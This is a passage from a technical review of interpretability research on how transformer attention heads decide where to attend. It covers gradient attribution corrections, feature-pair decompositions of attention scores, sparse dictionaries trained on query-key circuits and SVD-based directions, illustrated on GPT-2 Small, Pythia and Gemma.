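Kramár and colleagues tested this on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, comparing the estimated ranking of nodes with the ranking from actual patching. On a prompt pair about cities and their countries, the ordinary gradient ranked many influential queries and keys in the 12-billion-parameter model far too low. Replacing many of these nodes changed the attention pattern a lot, as expected if saturation was the cause. The correction removed a large part of these errors and helped more here than the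 group's other change, which repeats the backward pass with one layer's gradient removed each time to uncover effects that cancel.

This is good evidence that the correction finds important nodes that the gradient misses. It is weaker evidence about the size of their effects, because the group evaluated only rankings and the compute needed to find the top nodes. Because each node is a whole query or key vector, the results show that a head's query mattered, separately from its values, but not which features in the query were responsible.

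*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) keeps the gradient but changes how it passes through attention. It halves the gradient at the product of attention weights and values, and again at the product of queries and keys. Values therefore receive half their original credit, and queries and keys each receive a quarter of theirs. In our example, this alone would change the three edges to 1.06, 0.38 and 0.38, which sum to 1.81, much closer to the true 2.11.

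The method also computes the softmax's gradient as if attention were spread more evenly. This matters when two positions carry the same content. Lowering one position's score moves attention to the other, so the ordinary gradient is near zero even if the head depends on the two together. Neither change labels an edge as value or query-key.

### Separate labels for queries, keys and values

*Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) keeps the routes through attention separate without using gradients. After a single run of the model, its method traces credit backwards from the output through attention heads and MLP layers, not SAE features. At each head, the trace splits into separate branches for the value, key and query, and every path records which branch it took.

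For the key and query branches, the method uses the one-sided splits described earlier, so it doesn't show which query component matched which key component. It also gives each branch a fixed third of the credit, however much that branch mattered. A head that attends to the same place regardless of its query still passes a third of its credit to the query. Because the split uses raw scores, a component that adds equally to every position's score receives credit even though the softmax cancels its contribution.

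The labels nevertheless agree with known circuits. On 100 IOI prompts in GPT-2 Small, Chen and colleagues looked for the three connections that Wang, Variengien and colleagues had described, each in its expected branch. S-inhibition heads were typically the top-ranked attention heads on the query side of the name movers. Previous-token heads were among the top 100 components on the key side of induction heads in 98% of traces. On the value side of S-inhibition heads, duplicate-token heads were in the top 100 in 95% of traces and induction heads in 96%. The test somewhat favours the method, because Chen and colleagues knew which branch to examine. They say that ranking components without such knowledge remains an open problem.

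Leaving out branches made the results much worse. With only the key branch, the indirect object was the token with the most credit on 1% to 21% of prompts, depending on other settings. With all three branches, this rose to between 51% and 97%. The comparison adds the query and value branches at the same time, so it doesn't show how much the query branch contributed.

The key branch also offers a clue to the S-inhibition heads' attention patterns, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues could not explain. Induction and duplicate-token heads are among the main inputs to the S-inhibition heads' keys in more than 90% of traces. The heads that supply what the S-inhibition heads copy may therefore also help them find the second "John". Testing this would require knowing which features the induction and duplicate-token heads write into the key and which query features respond to them.

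## What does splitting an attention score into pairs of features explain?

Splitting a score into feature pairs often reveals a readable match between a feature at the current token and one at the token the head attends to. An analyst can then continue a trace through the attention pattern instead of stopping there. It is less certain that the match determined where the head attended, because most of the evidence is large terms in single scores on hand-picked prompts.

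### Tracing in two steps

A head computes its attention pattern first and then copies information along it. Ge and colleagues trace in the opposite order, because the value path shows which of the model's many attention weights mattered for the output:

1. Hold the attention patterns fixed, trace the output back through value paths and transcoders, and remove features that contribute little.
2. Choose a head that carried much of what remains, split its attention score into feature pairs, and trace both features of a leading pair back as in step 1. If another head supplied one of them, repeat step 2 for that head.

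The removal in step 1 is automatic. The group's algorithm works backwards from the output and cuts a feature as soon as its attribution falls below a threshold, so no attribution passes through that feature to earlier ones. The usual method calculates every attribution first and cuts afterwards, so a surviving feature's rank may depend on a path that is no longer in the graph. On 20 prompts from the indirect object task, cutting along the way consistently recovered more of the output with the same number of features.

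However, the threshold is positive, so the rule also cuts every feature that lowers the output. This rule would have removed the closing-bracket feature described in the previous section, which Ge and colleagues found by inspecting contributions by hand.

Step 2 relies on judgment. The analyst chooses the heads and scores to explain, reads the pairs, and decides which represent the same idea.

### From "Web" to "M"

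The group's clearest example uses the text "Video in WebM support: Your browser doesn't support HTML5 video in WebM." GPT-2 Small's tokenizer splits "WebM" into two tokens, "Web" and "M". At the second "Web", an active induction feature raises the probability of single capital letters, which helps the model predict "M".

The value path leads back to the first "M". One feature from the first MLP layer, which indicates the token "M", contributes 35.0% of the induction feature's activation. The next seven features contribute another 33.0%, and each indicates either "M" or a single capital letter. Most of this information arrives through head 5.1, one of the two induction heads in layer 5.

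So far the trace shows only that the model copied "M". Ge and colleagues then split head 5.1's score for the second "Web" and the first "M". The top pairs each combine a "Web" feature in the query with a "preceded by Web" feature in the key. The "Web" features come from the first two MLP layers, and the "preceded by Web" features come from attention layer 2, mainly through head 2.2, which attends to the previous token. The group then split head 2.2's score and reached features in the first attention layer that collect information from the position embeddings.

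The trace therefore follows its leading terms back to tokens and positions. It also includes the first "Web", which affects the prediction only by marking the "M" after it.

The match between "Web" and "preceded by Web" can't fully explain head 5.1, though. Kissane and colleagues found that this head attends strongly to the token to be copied only when at least two tokens match. In the WebM text, two tokens match because "in" comes before "Web" both times, but the leading pairs concern only "Web". Those pairs should still be present if a different word came before the second "Web", although the head would probably attend to "M" much less. Smaller pairs involving "in" or the scores at other positions might account for the difference. Splitting the scores again on a text where only one token matches could help separate these explanations.

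The example also shows why someone has to group the pairs. The dictionaries of different modules can each contain a version of the same feature. Here, two "Web" features and two "preceded by Web" features take part, so a single match can appear in the list as four pairs.

### The same heads with different features

Ge and colleagues compared two prompts from the indirect object task that differ only in the order of the first two names. One begins "When John and Mary went to the store" and the other "When Mary and John went to the store". Both continue "John gave the bag to", and the answer to both is "Mary". The traces go through the same kinds of heads that Wang, Variengien and colleagues identified, but the features that guide the name movers differ between the two prompts.

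| Token | "When John and Mary …" | "When Mary and John …" |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | A name that follows "and" | The first mention of a name that seems important |
| Second "John" | "John" came before "and" earlier | "John" came at the end of an "A and B" phrase earlier |
| "to" | Look for the name after "and" | Look for the central name |

In the John-first prompt, an induction head matches the second "John" with a "preceded by John" feature on the word "and", and copies information about "and" to the second "John". There it activates a feature that raises the probability of "and" as the next word. The next word is "gave", but the feature is useful later, at "to", where it helps activate another feature, which represents that a name follows "and". In the name movers, this later feature in the query pairs with the "name that follows 'and'" feature in the key at "Mary".

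The name movers can't use the same match in the Mary-first prompt. A token can't attend to later tokens, so nothing at "Mary" can record that "and" comes next. Instead, the key contains a feature for a central person or object, and the query contains a feature for attending to one. If an earlier sentence had introduced another central name, the head might retrieve that one. Ge and colleagues consider this reasonable, since the other name could also be a correct answer.

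These traces fit Kissane and colleagues' finding that the signal at the second "John" records whether the name first appeared before or after "and". They also suggest how the name movers use that signal. But Kissane and colleagues tested their claim by changing activations. Ge and colleagues relied on attribution for one prompt of each kind, and they call both their reading of the John-first circuit and their diagram of the differences "non-rigorous".

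Parts of the account go beyond what the graph can show. According to Ge and colleagues, the repeated "John" in the Mary-first prompt suppresses the feature that looks for a name after "and". Their graph contains only active features, so it leaves out suppressed ones, and showing what suppressed this feature would take a separate calculation. They also write that the two circuits consist of completely different features, but their appendix lists several groups that play the same role in both, including those for the names themselves and for "preceded by John". The circuits differ in the features that link these groups.

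A direct test would remove the "name that follows 'and'" feature from the name movers' keys, leave their values alone, and check whether attention to "Mary" falls. Kamath and colleagues later ran tests of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku, changing one side of a match at a time.

### What the largest terms can miss

The list of pairs behind each of these explanations is very long. With the dictionaries that Ge and colleagues trained, an average of about 558 features from earlier attention and MLP layers are active at each position in the input to head 5.1, so one of its attention scores has about 311,000 feature pairs. For a name mover in layer 9, the figures are about 1,360 features and 1.85 million pairs.

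Most of these pairs add very little to the score, but together they can add a lot. If each pair in head 5.1's score added 0.00001, they would add about 3 in total, more than the gap of 2 that decided the earlier softmax example. A few readable top pairs may therefore explain only a small part of the score, so it helps to report the remainder too. Lee and colleagues plot the part of each score that the features they study leave unexplained.

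The choice of score also matters. Step 2 starts with heads that carried a lot of information, and those heads usually paid a lot of attention to the source position. A feature pair can also increase that attention by lowering the score at a rival position, but this pair will not appear in the chosen score. Suppose "Mary" has a score of 6 and "John" would have a score of 7, giving "Mary" a weight of 0.27. If one feature pair lowers the score for "John" to 4, the weight on "Mary" rises to 0.88. An analyst who splits only the score for "Mary" will miss that pair.

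This is a concern for the indirect object task, because Wang, Variengien and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads make the name movers attend less to "John", while Ge and colleagues describe a search for "Mary". Both descriptions could be right, but finding out how much each effect contributes would require splitting the attention scores for both names.

The same gap appears in the Othello model on which He and colleagues first tried the method. One of its heads attends to the opponent's moves. For a black move attending to the white move before it, the largest pairs combined features and position embeddings that indicate "black" in the query with others that indicate "white" in the key. This seems a plausible reason for the high score. Explaining why the head doesn't attend to black's own earlier moves would also require showing that "black" paired with "black" gives a lower score.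 He and colleagues acknowledge that their method splits individual scores and doesn't explain why some are higher than others.

One alternative is to rank features by how much they change the attention pattern. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) does this for sparse replacement heads. To measure a feature's influence on the query, it removes the feature, recomputes the pattern with the keys unchanged, and compares the two patterns using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

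In the earlier softmax example, a list of score terms would show a 6 for the query feature whether the rival's score of 4 came from a bias or from the same query feature. Removing that feature gives a KL divergence of about 3.18 in the first case and about 0.33 in the second.

The paper ranks features by their highest divergence over a million tokens, so a feature that matters a lot on one token can rank above one that matters moderately on thousands. The measure also covers only one feature at a time. It shows that a query feature affects the pattern, but finding the key features it interacts with still requires splitting the scores.

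### Feature tables without a prompt

If we leave out rotary encodings and approximate the normalisation, the weight between two features in a split score, $d_p^\top W_{QK}\, d'_r$, is the same for every prompt, so an analyst can calculate it for every pair of features in a dictionary without running the model.

An exploratory 2024 post, *attention feature tables in gemma 2 residual streams*, split attention scores into pairs of features at layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. It used a public SAE with about 16,000 features, trained on the residual stream after layer 12. The post multiplied each decoder vector by the normalisation layer's trained coefficients, then by each head's query and key matrices. The dot products of the resulting queries and keys form a table of over 250 million weights per head. A similar table for the value path links these features to those of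 the SAE one layer later.

The post found the value-path connections generally easier to interpret. For example, a feature for references to scientific studies promotes one for verb forms that express completed actions, which are common in scientific writing. The strongest query-key pair in head 0 has a negative weight and connects a query feature for numbers in lists with a key feature for the Hall of Fame. The same query feature appears in 14 of the 31 strongest pairs. The post suggests that features may recur because the normalisation coefficients amplify them.

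Head 7 has a clearer structure. Many of its strongest weights connect a feature with itself, so a token about legal matters tends to attend to other tokens about legal matters. Features also form groups like this one:

| | Key: LaTeX formatting | Key: conjunctions |
|---|---|---|
| Query: LaTeX formatting | 0.286 | −0.285 |
| Query: conjunctions | −0.273 | 0.271 |

Each feature increases attention from tokens with the same feature and decreases it from tokens with the other. The four weights are close to what a single direction would produce. If LaTeX has a positive value along that direction and conjunctions have a negative one, the products of these values have the same pattern of signs as the weights. A single direction would also make the product of the two weights on one diagonal equal the product on the other, and here the two products are 0.0774 and 0.0779. A list of pairs can therefore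 make a simple computation look more complicated than it is.

Most importantly, these tables don't show which features occur together. A large weight has no effect if its two features never appear in the same text, or never in the right order. The table for head 0, for example, doesn't show whether lists of numbers often follow mentions of the Hall of Fame. Activations can also reverse the ranking by weight. A pair with a weight of 0.1 and two activations of 2 adds 0.4 to the score, while a pair with a weight of 0.03 and activations of 20 and 10 adds 6.

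Even for features that appear often, the weights in the table can be misleading if the features nearly always appear together. Suppose two query features are always active at the same strength, and a key feature has a weight of 0.3 with one and −0.3 with the other. The table contains two strong connections, but their contributions always cancel. Discovering this requires running the model on text, which gives up much of the advantage of a table that needs no prompt.

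The Gemma tables also leave out the model's rotary encodings, so the weights are correct only for two features at the same position. A rough separate estimate in the post suggests that head 0 mostly attends to the previous token. If so, distance may determine most of its pattern, and even the strongest content pairs may matter little. The feature labels add more uncertainty because a language model wrote them and many are poor, according to the post.

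Liu and Deng (2026) provide better evidence that the weights identify features that influence attention. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, they calculated similar tables for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 and applied a softmax to each row, as if every feature in the dictionary were competing for attention at once. They then looked for query features with more than 95% of this simulated attention on ten keys, and key features that received a large share of it from several queries.

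They tested each feature by removing it from the text that activated it most strongly. For comparison, they removed another feature that was active at the same position and had a decoder vector of similar length. Over 35 rounds with up to 100 features each, the typical effect of a selected query feature on attention was 43 to 2,161 times that of the comparison feature. For key features, the ratio was 9 to 37.

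These effects are large, though they were measured where each feature was strongest. They are good evidence that the features that guide a head can be identified from the trained weights alone. But removing a feature tests its whole row or column of the table at once, so the results don't show that a query feature directs attention to the particular keys listed for it.

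## Can a dictionary be trained to reproduce attention patterns?

Most of the feature pairs in the previous section came from dictionaries that researchers trained for another purpose, usually to rebuild the residual stream. Researchers can instead train a dictionary to reproduce the attention pattern itself. In 2024 this worked well on three layers of GPT-2 Small, with surprisingly few features. A stricter version that Anthropic tried in 2025 did not match the patterns closely, and nobody seems to have scaled either approach to a large model.

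### Two dictionaries and one pattern

In *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Wynroe and Sharkey (2024) trained two dictionaries side by side for each layer they studied. Both take the normalised residual stream at the layer's input. One is trained to produce the queries of all 12 heads, and the other the keys. Because each dictionary's target differs from its input, they are transcoders rather than autoencoders.

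Write $f^Q$ and $f^K$ for the feature activations in the two dictionaries, and $\hat q$ and $\hat k$ for the queries and keys they produce. Let $D(a, b)$ be the KL divergence between the model's own attention pattern and the pattern that queries $a$ and keys $b$ would give. Leaving out the relative weights of the terms, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = D(\hat q, \hat k) + D(\hat q, k) + D(q, \hat k) + \lambda \left( \|f^Q\|_{0.5} + \|f^K\|_{0.5} \right).$$

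The first term is the real goal. It doesn't reward accurate queries and keys for their own sake, so the dictionaries can ignore differences between attention scores that the softmax suppresses.

The next two terms each combine one dictionary's output with the model's own queries or keys. Without them, the dictionaries could rotate all queries and keys in the same way, which would leave every dot product and pattern unchanged. The terms also made early training more stable. The authors said in the comments on the post that training still converged without them but took longer and ended with slightly larger errors.

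The last term encourages sparsity more strongly than the usual L1 penalty because it uses square roots of activations. Four features with an activation of 1 each have the same total L1 penalty as one feature with an activation of 4. But their square roots sum to 4, while the single feature's square root is 2, so the new penalty favours concentrating activation in one feature.

Training dictionaries to reproduce the attention pattern seems to require far fewer features than training them to rebuild the activations. Wynroe and Sharkey used 2,400 features on each side. In a brief early comparison, dictionaries trained to rebuild the activations needed about 16,000 features to give similarly good patterns. Wynroe and Sharkey hadn't tuned those dictionaries carefully, so the true difference may be smaller.

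### The pair mask

The two dictionaries provide features for queries and keys, but they don't show which query features matter to which key features. If $d^h_p$ and $d'^h_r$ are the parts of two decoder vectors that belong to head $h$, their dot product

$$M^h_{pr} = d^h_p \cdot d'^h_r$$

is what the pair adds to that head's score when both features have an activation of 1. The largest weights can mislead for the same reasons as in the Gemma tables, and Wynroe and Sharkey add another. A dictionary could save space by giving similar directions to a query feature and a key feature that never meet, and their large weight would then be a side effect of this packing.

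The second stage of the method therefore keeps the features and trains a mask $m$ with one value for each pair of features in each head. The score becomes

$$s^h_{ij} = \sum_{p,r} f^Q_{i,p} \left( M^h_{pr}\, m^h_{pr} \right) f^K_{j,r} + \sum_r \left( b^h_Q \cdot d'^h_r \right) f^K_{j,r},$$

where $b^h_Q$ is the query dictionary's bias for head $h$. The authors mention the second sum only in a footnote, and a commenter asked what it was for. It plays the same role as the query bias in the original model. The key dictionary's bias needs no such term because the softmax cancels it.

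Every mask value starts at 1. Training again minimises the KL divergence from the true pattern, together with a sparsity penalty on the mask. If two features never occur together, their mask value has no effect on the pattern, so the penalty pushes it to zero. The mask can also remove pairs whose contributions always cancel, like the two strong but useless connections in the earlier example, because removing both lowers the penalty without changing any score.

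### What survived

Wynroe and Sharkey applied the method to layers 2, 6 and 10 of GPT-2 Small. Each dictionary had an L0 of 14 to 20. With 2,400 features on each side and 12 heads, the mask has $2{,}400 \times 2{,}400 \times 12$, or about 69 million, entries. Between 25,000 and 51,000 of them remained, less than 0.1%.

The mask accounts for only part of this reduction, because roughly 80% to 95% of the features in each dictionary had already died. The table shows how many features were still alive and how many mask entries they could fill.

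| Layer | Live query features | Live key features | Possible entries over 12 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 144 | 524 | 905,000 |
| 6 | 157 | 256 | 482,000 |
| 10 | 270 | 466 | 1,510,000 |

The paper reports that the mask removed 80% to 90% of the entries among live features, although the counts in the table imply at least 89%. Either way, a live query feature interacts with a minority of live key features in any one head. But 25,000 weights per layer are still too many to read one by one, so an analyst would start from the pairs active on a given text.

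So many dead features might mean that a layer uses only a few hundred features to decide where to attend. They might also result from poor training, since Wynroe and Sharkey didn't use the standard technique for reviving dead features. The number of live features stayed similar when they changed the learning rate and the dictionary size, which normally affect it a good deal. This favours the first explanation but doesn't rule out a flaw common to all the runs.

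The live features were also active much more often than features usually are. If 14 to 20 of 144 query features are active at once, each is active on 10% to 14% of tokens on average. Key features in the same layer are active on about 3% to 4%. Superposition relies on features being rarely active, so these high rates could mean that the features interfere with each other more, or that the dictionaries had not fully separated them.

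### How much the recovered loss proves

The reconstructed patterns looked highly accurate, with small errors where a head spread its attention over many tokens. Wynroe and Sharkey also put them into the model in place of the true patterns, which recovered almost all of the prediction loss caused by setting the patterns to zero.

This comparison is weaker than it sounds because removing one layer's attention pattern does relatively little harm, as the paper notes. Suppose the model's loss is 3.00 with the true pattern, 3.05 with the pattern set to zero and 3.005 with the reconstruction. The reconstruction recovers 90% of the loss. But if a pattern that always attends to the previous token gave a loss of 3.02, it would recover 60% without using any information about content. A high percentage would therefore be poor evidence that the features had captured why the heads attend where they do.

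The average can also hide serious errors on the few tokens where this layer's attention determines the answer. A harder test would compare the reconstruction with each head's average attention at each distance, and report results separately for tokens where the true pattern departs from that average.

### Names, dates and the first token

Wynroe and Sharkey also tested the method on the indirect object task, which they had not chosen for its ease. Head 10.0 is a name mover, whereas head 10.7 lowers the probability of a name it attends to. The same feature pair ranked first for both heads. Its key feature is active on names, and its query feature is active where a name would make sense next, often after a verb or preposition in a text about several people. Since both heads rely on the same match, their opposite effects must come largely from their value paths.

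This pair explains why the heads attend to names, but probably not why they choose "Mary" over "John", because a feature for names in general would be active on both. That choice depends on the signal from the S-inhibition heads, so explaining it would require other pairs, or differences in how strongly the name feature is active on the two names.

Another query feature, active on titles that a name should follow, also directs attention to the name feature. Head 10.0 does not respond equally to all the query features that direct attention to names. The authors suggest that this may be why GPT-2 Small has several name movers that seem redundant. Copying names could be several tasks, which the model divides among heads that also do other work. Testing this idea would require checking whether the name movers differ in which of these query features they respond to.

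Some randomly chosen features also form sensible pairs. In layer 10, a query feature for months pairs with a key feature for numbers, which might help the model guess the day in a date. Another query feature is active on prompts to subscribe or follow, and its key feature is active on social media text that indicates what to subscribe to, such as videos or news.

The most useful example is a query feature that is active very often and whose top examples made no sense to Wynroe and Sharkey. They looked up its partners in the masked table and found that one of the strongest is a key feature active only on the start-of-text marker. Several heads use this pair. The query feature therefore seems to make these heads attend to the first token, which Wynroe and Sharkey describe as a way to turn a head off.

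For example, if a relevant token has a score of 4 and the first token has a score of 3, the relevant token gets about 73% of the attention. If the query feature adds 4 to the first token's score, the relevant token's share falls to about 5%, and the head copies very little from it. A model would often need a head to copy very little, which could explain why the feature is active on so many tokens. The feature also suggests that the current token, and not only a fixed bias, affects how much heads attend to the first token by default.

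These interpretations are based on the texts that activate each feature most strongly. Wynroe and Sharkey warn that such examples make it easy to see patterns that aren't there, probably even more so when interpreting a pair of features. They could not interpret many of their features and pairs. A direct test would be to remove the first-token feature and check whether heads return their attention to other tokens.

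### Position and the value path

A commenter worried that the dictionaries might mix position with meaning, so that a feature responds to a certain kind of word only in a certain part of the text. The commenter suggested calculating how much of each feature's activation is explained by position alone. If the share was always close to 0% or 100%, the dictionaries would have kept position and meaning separate.

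The concern is serious for layer 2, which contains the previous-token head from the "WebM" example. GPT-2 Small can process 1,024 tokens, but the layer's dictionary has only 144 live query features, so it can't have one for every position. If it reproduces the previous-token pattern over long texts, it must combine broad positional features or rely on differences in their strength. This could be one reason the features are active so often. The commenter proposed removing position from the queries and keys before training and adding the effect of distance back separately.

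In another exchange, about the value path, a commenter suggested training SAEs on the residual stream before and after the attention layer and connecting their features through the fixed product of weights that appears in a value-path edge. The authors agreed that this part should be easier. They expected the difficulty to be in joining the two halves into one account of the layer, and said it wasn't clear how far to treat them as independent.

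Jermyn and colleagues later found evidence that what an attention layer moves and how it moves it are not independent. They compared dictionaries that learned both jointly with dictionaries whose features came from an SAE that had no information about attention. The joint dictionaries had features that were easier to interpret, and they fitted the attention layer as well or better except at the lowest L0. Separate dictionaries for the two paths might therefore split what functions as a single unit in the model.

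### One query feature for each key feature

The table of pairs also limits the size of the dictionaries, because the full table has to be built before the mask can make it sparse. With 16,000 features on each side and 12 heads, the full table has about 3 billion entries, and with 100,000 features it has 120 billion. Wynroe and Sharkey list this as a possible obstacle to scaling.

Jermyn and colleagues tried a design, called QK diagonalization, that avoids the table. It passes a head's queries and keys through separate encoders, but query feature $p$ can interact only with key feature $p$. The reconstructed score is

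$$\hat s_{ij} = \sum_p g_p(q_i)\, g'_p(k_j),$$

where $g_p$ and $g'_p$ are the activations of the two matching features. A thousand features now have a thousand interactions per head instead of a million. The price is that a feature with several partners has to appear several times. The name feature in layer 10, for instance, would need one copy for the query feature on prepositions and another for the one on titles.

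In training, the team applied a softmax to the reconstructed scores and penalised the squared difference between the result and the true pattern. They also applied sparsity penalties to the activations on each side and to the products of those activations. Some versions covered all the heads in a layer and learned how much each feature contributes to each head. Others left out the softmax and predicted the pattern directly.

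The team wanted a normalised error of about 0.25 or less with an L0 well below the number of dimensions in a head. A head with 64 dimensions already computes each attention score as a sum of 64 products, one per dimension, so a decomposition with 64 active features would be no shorter. None of the versions clearly reached the target.

In almost all of them, about 1,000 induction features accounted for nearly all of the dictionary's performance, regardless of how many features it had. Many were easy to interpret and went beyond repeated tokens. Some performed induction on surnames, some on syllables that begin with C or K, and some on words for directions. Induction may suit the design because it matches an item with a record of the same item, which a single pair can represent.

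The remaining features contributed almost nothing. When the team trained on one head, these features were dead or nearly dead. When it trained on several heads without restricting the sign of their contributions, about half the features raised scores and half lowered them, so the effects cancelled.

Jermyn and colleagues offer two explanations. The design might be wrong, because a reasonable number of such features may be unable to reproduce a real attention pattern, or the design might be sound and the training at fault. They lean towards the first explanation, and one of their results supports it. Adding features normally reduces an autoencoder's error at a fixed L0, but it did not do so here.

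The cancelling features are harder to attribute to the design. Training penalises active features, so a dictionary without these features would have had the same error and a lower penalty, but training didn't find it. Better training might have removed these features without improving the fit, but their presence suggests that there were problems with the training as well as the design.

If the design is at fault, one number on each side may be too little for some matches. Jermyn and colleagues therefore moved on to high-rank features, in which each encoder produces a short vector and the score is the dot product of the two. One such feature could match any surname with a record of the same surname, while the original design might need a separate feature for each group of names.

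Later work points in the same direction. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, sparse replacement heads performed worse when their query-key circuits had few dimensions. The paper suggests that some units of attention may need several dimensions, as an induction head does if it looks for many different "previous token" features. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) also suspect that sums of one-dimensional heads can't approximate every real head. They think two to six dimensions might be enough for most attention features, but that some might need nearly as many as a whole head.

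Lee and colleagues, whose main method finds query-key directions without training a dictionary, found a further complication when they trained one attention head on a small artificial task. The head had to find an item by matching two sets of independent properties. When it had enough dimensions, each property interacted almost only with itself, as QK diagonalization assumes. With too few dimensions, the head compressed the properties and different ones began to interact. If real heads do this, a dictionary that allows only matching pairs has to account for these interactions as well as the matches.

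### Dictionaries for queries and keys since 2025

SAEs on queries and keys have since been useful in larger models, but for a different purpose. In *S3-Attention*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the keys of Llama, Mistral and Qwen2 models and applied the same SAEs to the queries, to find relevant passages in long documents without keeping every key and value in memory. The system records which features are active at each position. When a question arrives, it scores each position by which of the query's active features were also active in that position's key, giving rare features more weight.

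As in QK diagonalization, each feature interacts only with its own counterpart. A version of the system scored 24.87 on a set of long-document tasks with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 25.01 when the model had the full text. But this version also searches for matching words and always keeps the beginning and end of the document. The model then applies its ordinary attention to the selected passages. The result therefore shows that the combined search finds useful text, but it doesn't show that the features reproduce the attention pattern.

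Another possibility is to build the sparsity into the model. *Scaling Attention via Feature Sparsity* (2026) keeps only the few largest entries of each query and key, and computes each score from the entries kept in both, so each score is a short sum. However, the method is meant to make attention more efficient, and it does not require the remaining entries to have a readable meaning.

Other researchers have kept ordinary dictionaries and still found that few feature pairs interact strongly. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) calculates the query-key weights between features of a crosscoder, a kind of dictionary that usually covers several layers at once, and describes the interactions as quite sparse. It first calculates a head's default behavior from average activations for the query, the key or both, then examines how the features on a particular text change that behavior.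 The result agrees with Wynroe and Sharkey's finding that most pairs don't matter, but it doesn't rely on a trained mask. However, sparse weights alone don't show which pairs determine the attention pattern.

Kamath and colleagues chose residual-stream SAEs. One advantage of this choice is that the features in an attention score are also nodes in the attribution graph, so an analyst can trace them further back directly. Features trained only to reproduce attention patterns would first have to be connected to those nodes.

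The sparse replacement heads have come closest to routine use. Neuronpedia, a public platform for exploring features, includes them in circuit graphs for Qwen3-1.7B and lists the feature pairs that contribute most to where each head attends. These heads learn new query-key circuits, but each circuit is shared by a group of heads. The lists of pairs come from splitting the circuit's scores, as in the previous section. Luger and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that the field still has no equivalent of the transcoder for attention layers.

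## Can a head's query-key space be split into a few readable directions?

An analyst can extract matched pairs of directions from the weights of a head's QK circuit without training a dictionary. A few of these pairs often account for a whole attention score, but many of the directions have no clear meaning. Another method finds directions for one property at a time. These are easier to interpret, but the analyst has to choose the property beforehand.

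### Matched pairs of directions

The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces. For a head's query-key matrix it gives

$$W_{QK} = \sum_{k=1}^{R} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top, \qquad s_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{R} \sigma_k\, (u_k^\top x_i)(v_k^\top x_j).$$

Each $u_k$ is a direction on the query side, each $v_k$ is its partner on the key side, and the singular value $\sigma_k$ measures how strongly the two interact. The $u_k$ are at right angles to one another, and so are the $v_k$, so each $u_k$ interacts only with its own $v_k$. $R$ is the number of dimensions in the head, so a score in GPT-2 Small has at most 64 terms, however many features are active.

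Suppose a head reads two features, A and B, which lie at right angles. A feature in the query adds 2 to the score when it meets itself in the key and 1 when it meets the other feature:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = 3\,u_1 u_1^\top + 1\,u_2 u_2^\top, \qquad u_1 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt 2}\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}, \quad u_2 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt 2}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

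Each $v_k$ equals $u_k$ here because the matrix is symmetric. If both features are active at strength 1 in the query and the key, the four feature pairs contribute $2 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 6$. The SVD has only one nonzero term, $3 \times \sqrt2 \times \sqrt2 = 6$, because the inputs have no component along $u_2$. However, $u_1$ is a blend of A and B. If only A is active, the score of 2 comes from a single feature pair, while the SVD splits it into 1.5 and 0.5.

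When two singular values are equal, the directions aren't unique. The imaginary head with two specific matches, described earlier, had weights of 3 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Both its singular values are 3, so its features are a valid set of directions, but so are their sum and difference.

### How many directions a score uses

In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) split attention scores this way in GPT-2 Small, using 256 prompts from the indirect object task. They examined cases where a head puts more than half its attention on one token. To separate signal from noise, they set aside the largest group of terms whose sum is zero or less. If the terms are 10, 6, 2, 1, −1 and −3, the last four sum to −1, so the signal is the 10 and the 6.

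The signal typically contained 20 or fewer of the 64 directions, and often just two or three. Scores on short extracts of general text were similarly sparse. The differences between heads also made sense. A previous-token head, 4.11, mainly used one direction, and an S-inhibition head, 8.6, consistently used about six. A duplicate-token head, 3.0, used a broad set, as expected if it compares whole tokens.

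These counts partly reflect cancellation between positive and negative terms. If the −3 in the example were −10, the rule would also treat the 6 as noise, and the head would seem to use only one direction. Franco and Crovella noticed that strongly negative terms help determine when a head does not attend to a token, but their traces follow only positive terms.

A matrix with a few large singular values could also produce sparse scores even if its directions meant nothing. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) tested this on Pythia-160M in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* by rotating the directions at random while keeping the singular values. The sparsity disappeared, so it depends on where the directions point. In the heads they examined, one to four of the original directions were usually enough to account for a token's relative attention, which is its score minus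 the average score of the other tokens.

They also studied why singular directions might match features. In a small artificial model, they trained a head to attend whenever one chosen feature was in the query and another was in the key. The head developed a single large singular value, and that value's two singular directions lined up with the two features. They proved that the match is exact if the model's features spread evenly over all directions. When they used 20 pairs of features, all 20 lined up with singular directions, partly because training moved those features to right angles. The pairs had different target strengths, which avoided ties like the one above.

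Features in real models are less evenly spread. When the artificial features were almost as uneven as those in GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between features and singular directions stayed above 0.75. Two directions with a similarity of 0.75 are about 41 degrees apart, so a singular direction can be close to a feature and still have a large component unrelated to it. The study did not compare singular directions with known features in a real model.

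### Tracing signals between heads

To trace a circuit, Franco and Crovella calculate how much each earlier head wrote along the signal directions. If an earlier head added the vector $o$ at the query position, its contribution is

$$c = \sum_{k \in S} \sqrt{\sigma_k}\; u_k^\top o,$$

where $S$ is the set of signal directions. The key side uses $v_k$ instead. The square root divides each singular value equally between the two sides, which is another convention for sharing credit for a product. They keep the smallest group of heads that supplies 70% of the total contribution and repeat the process from each of those heads.

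Restricting the calculation to signal directions made the S-inhibition head 8.6 stand out as a contributor to the name mover 10.0. When measured over all directions, contributions appeared to come from many heads in the middle layers, which obscured the known connections.

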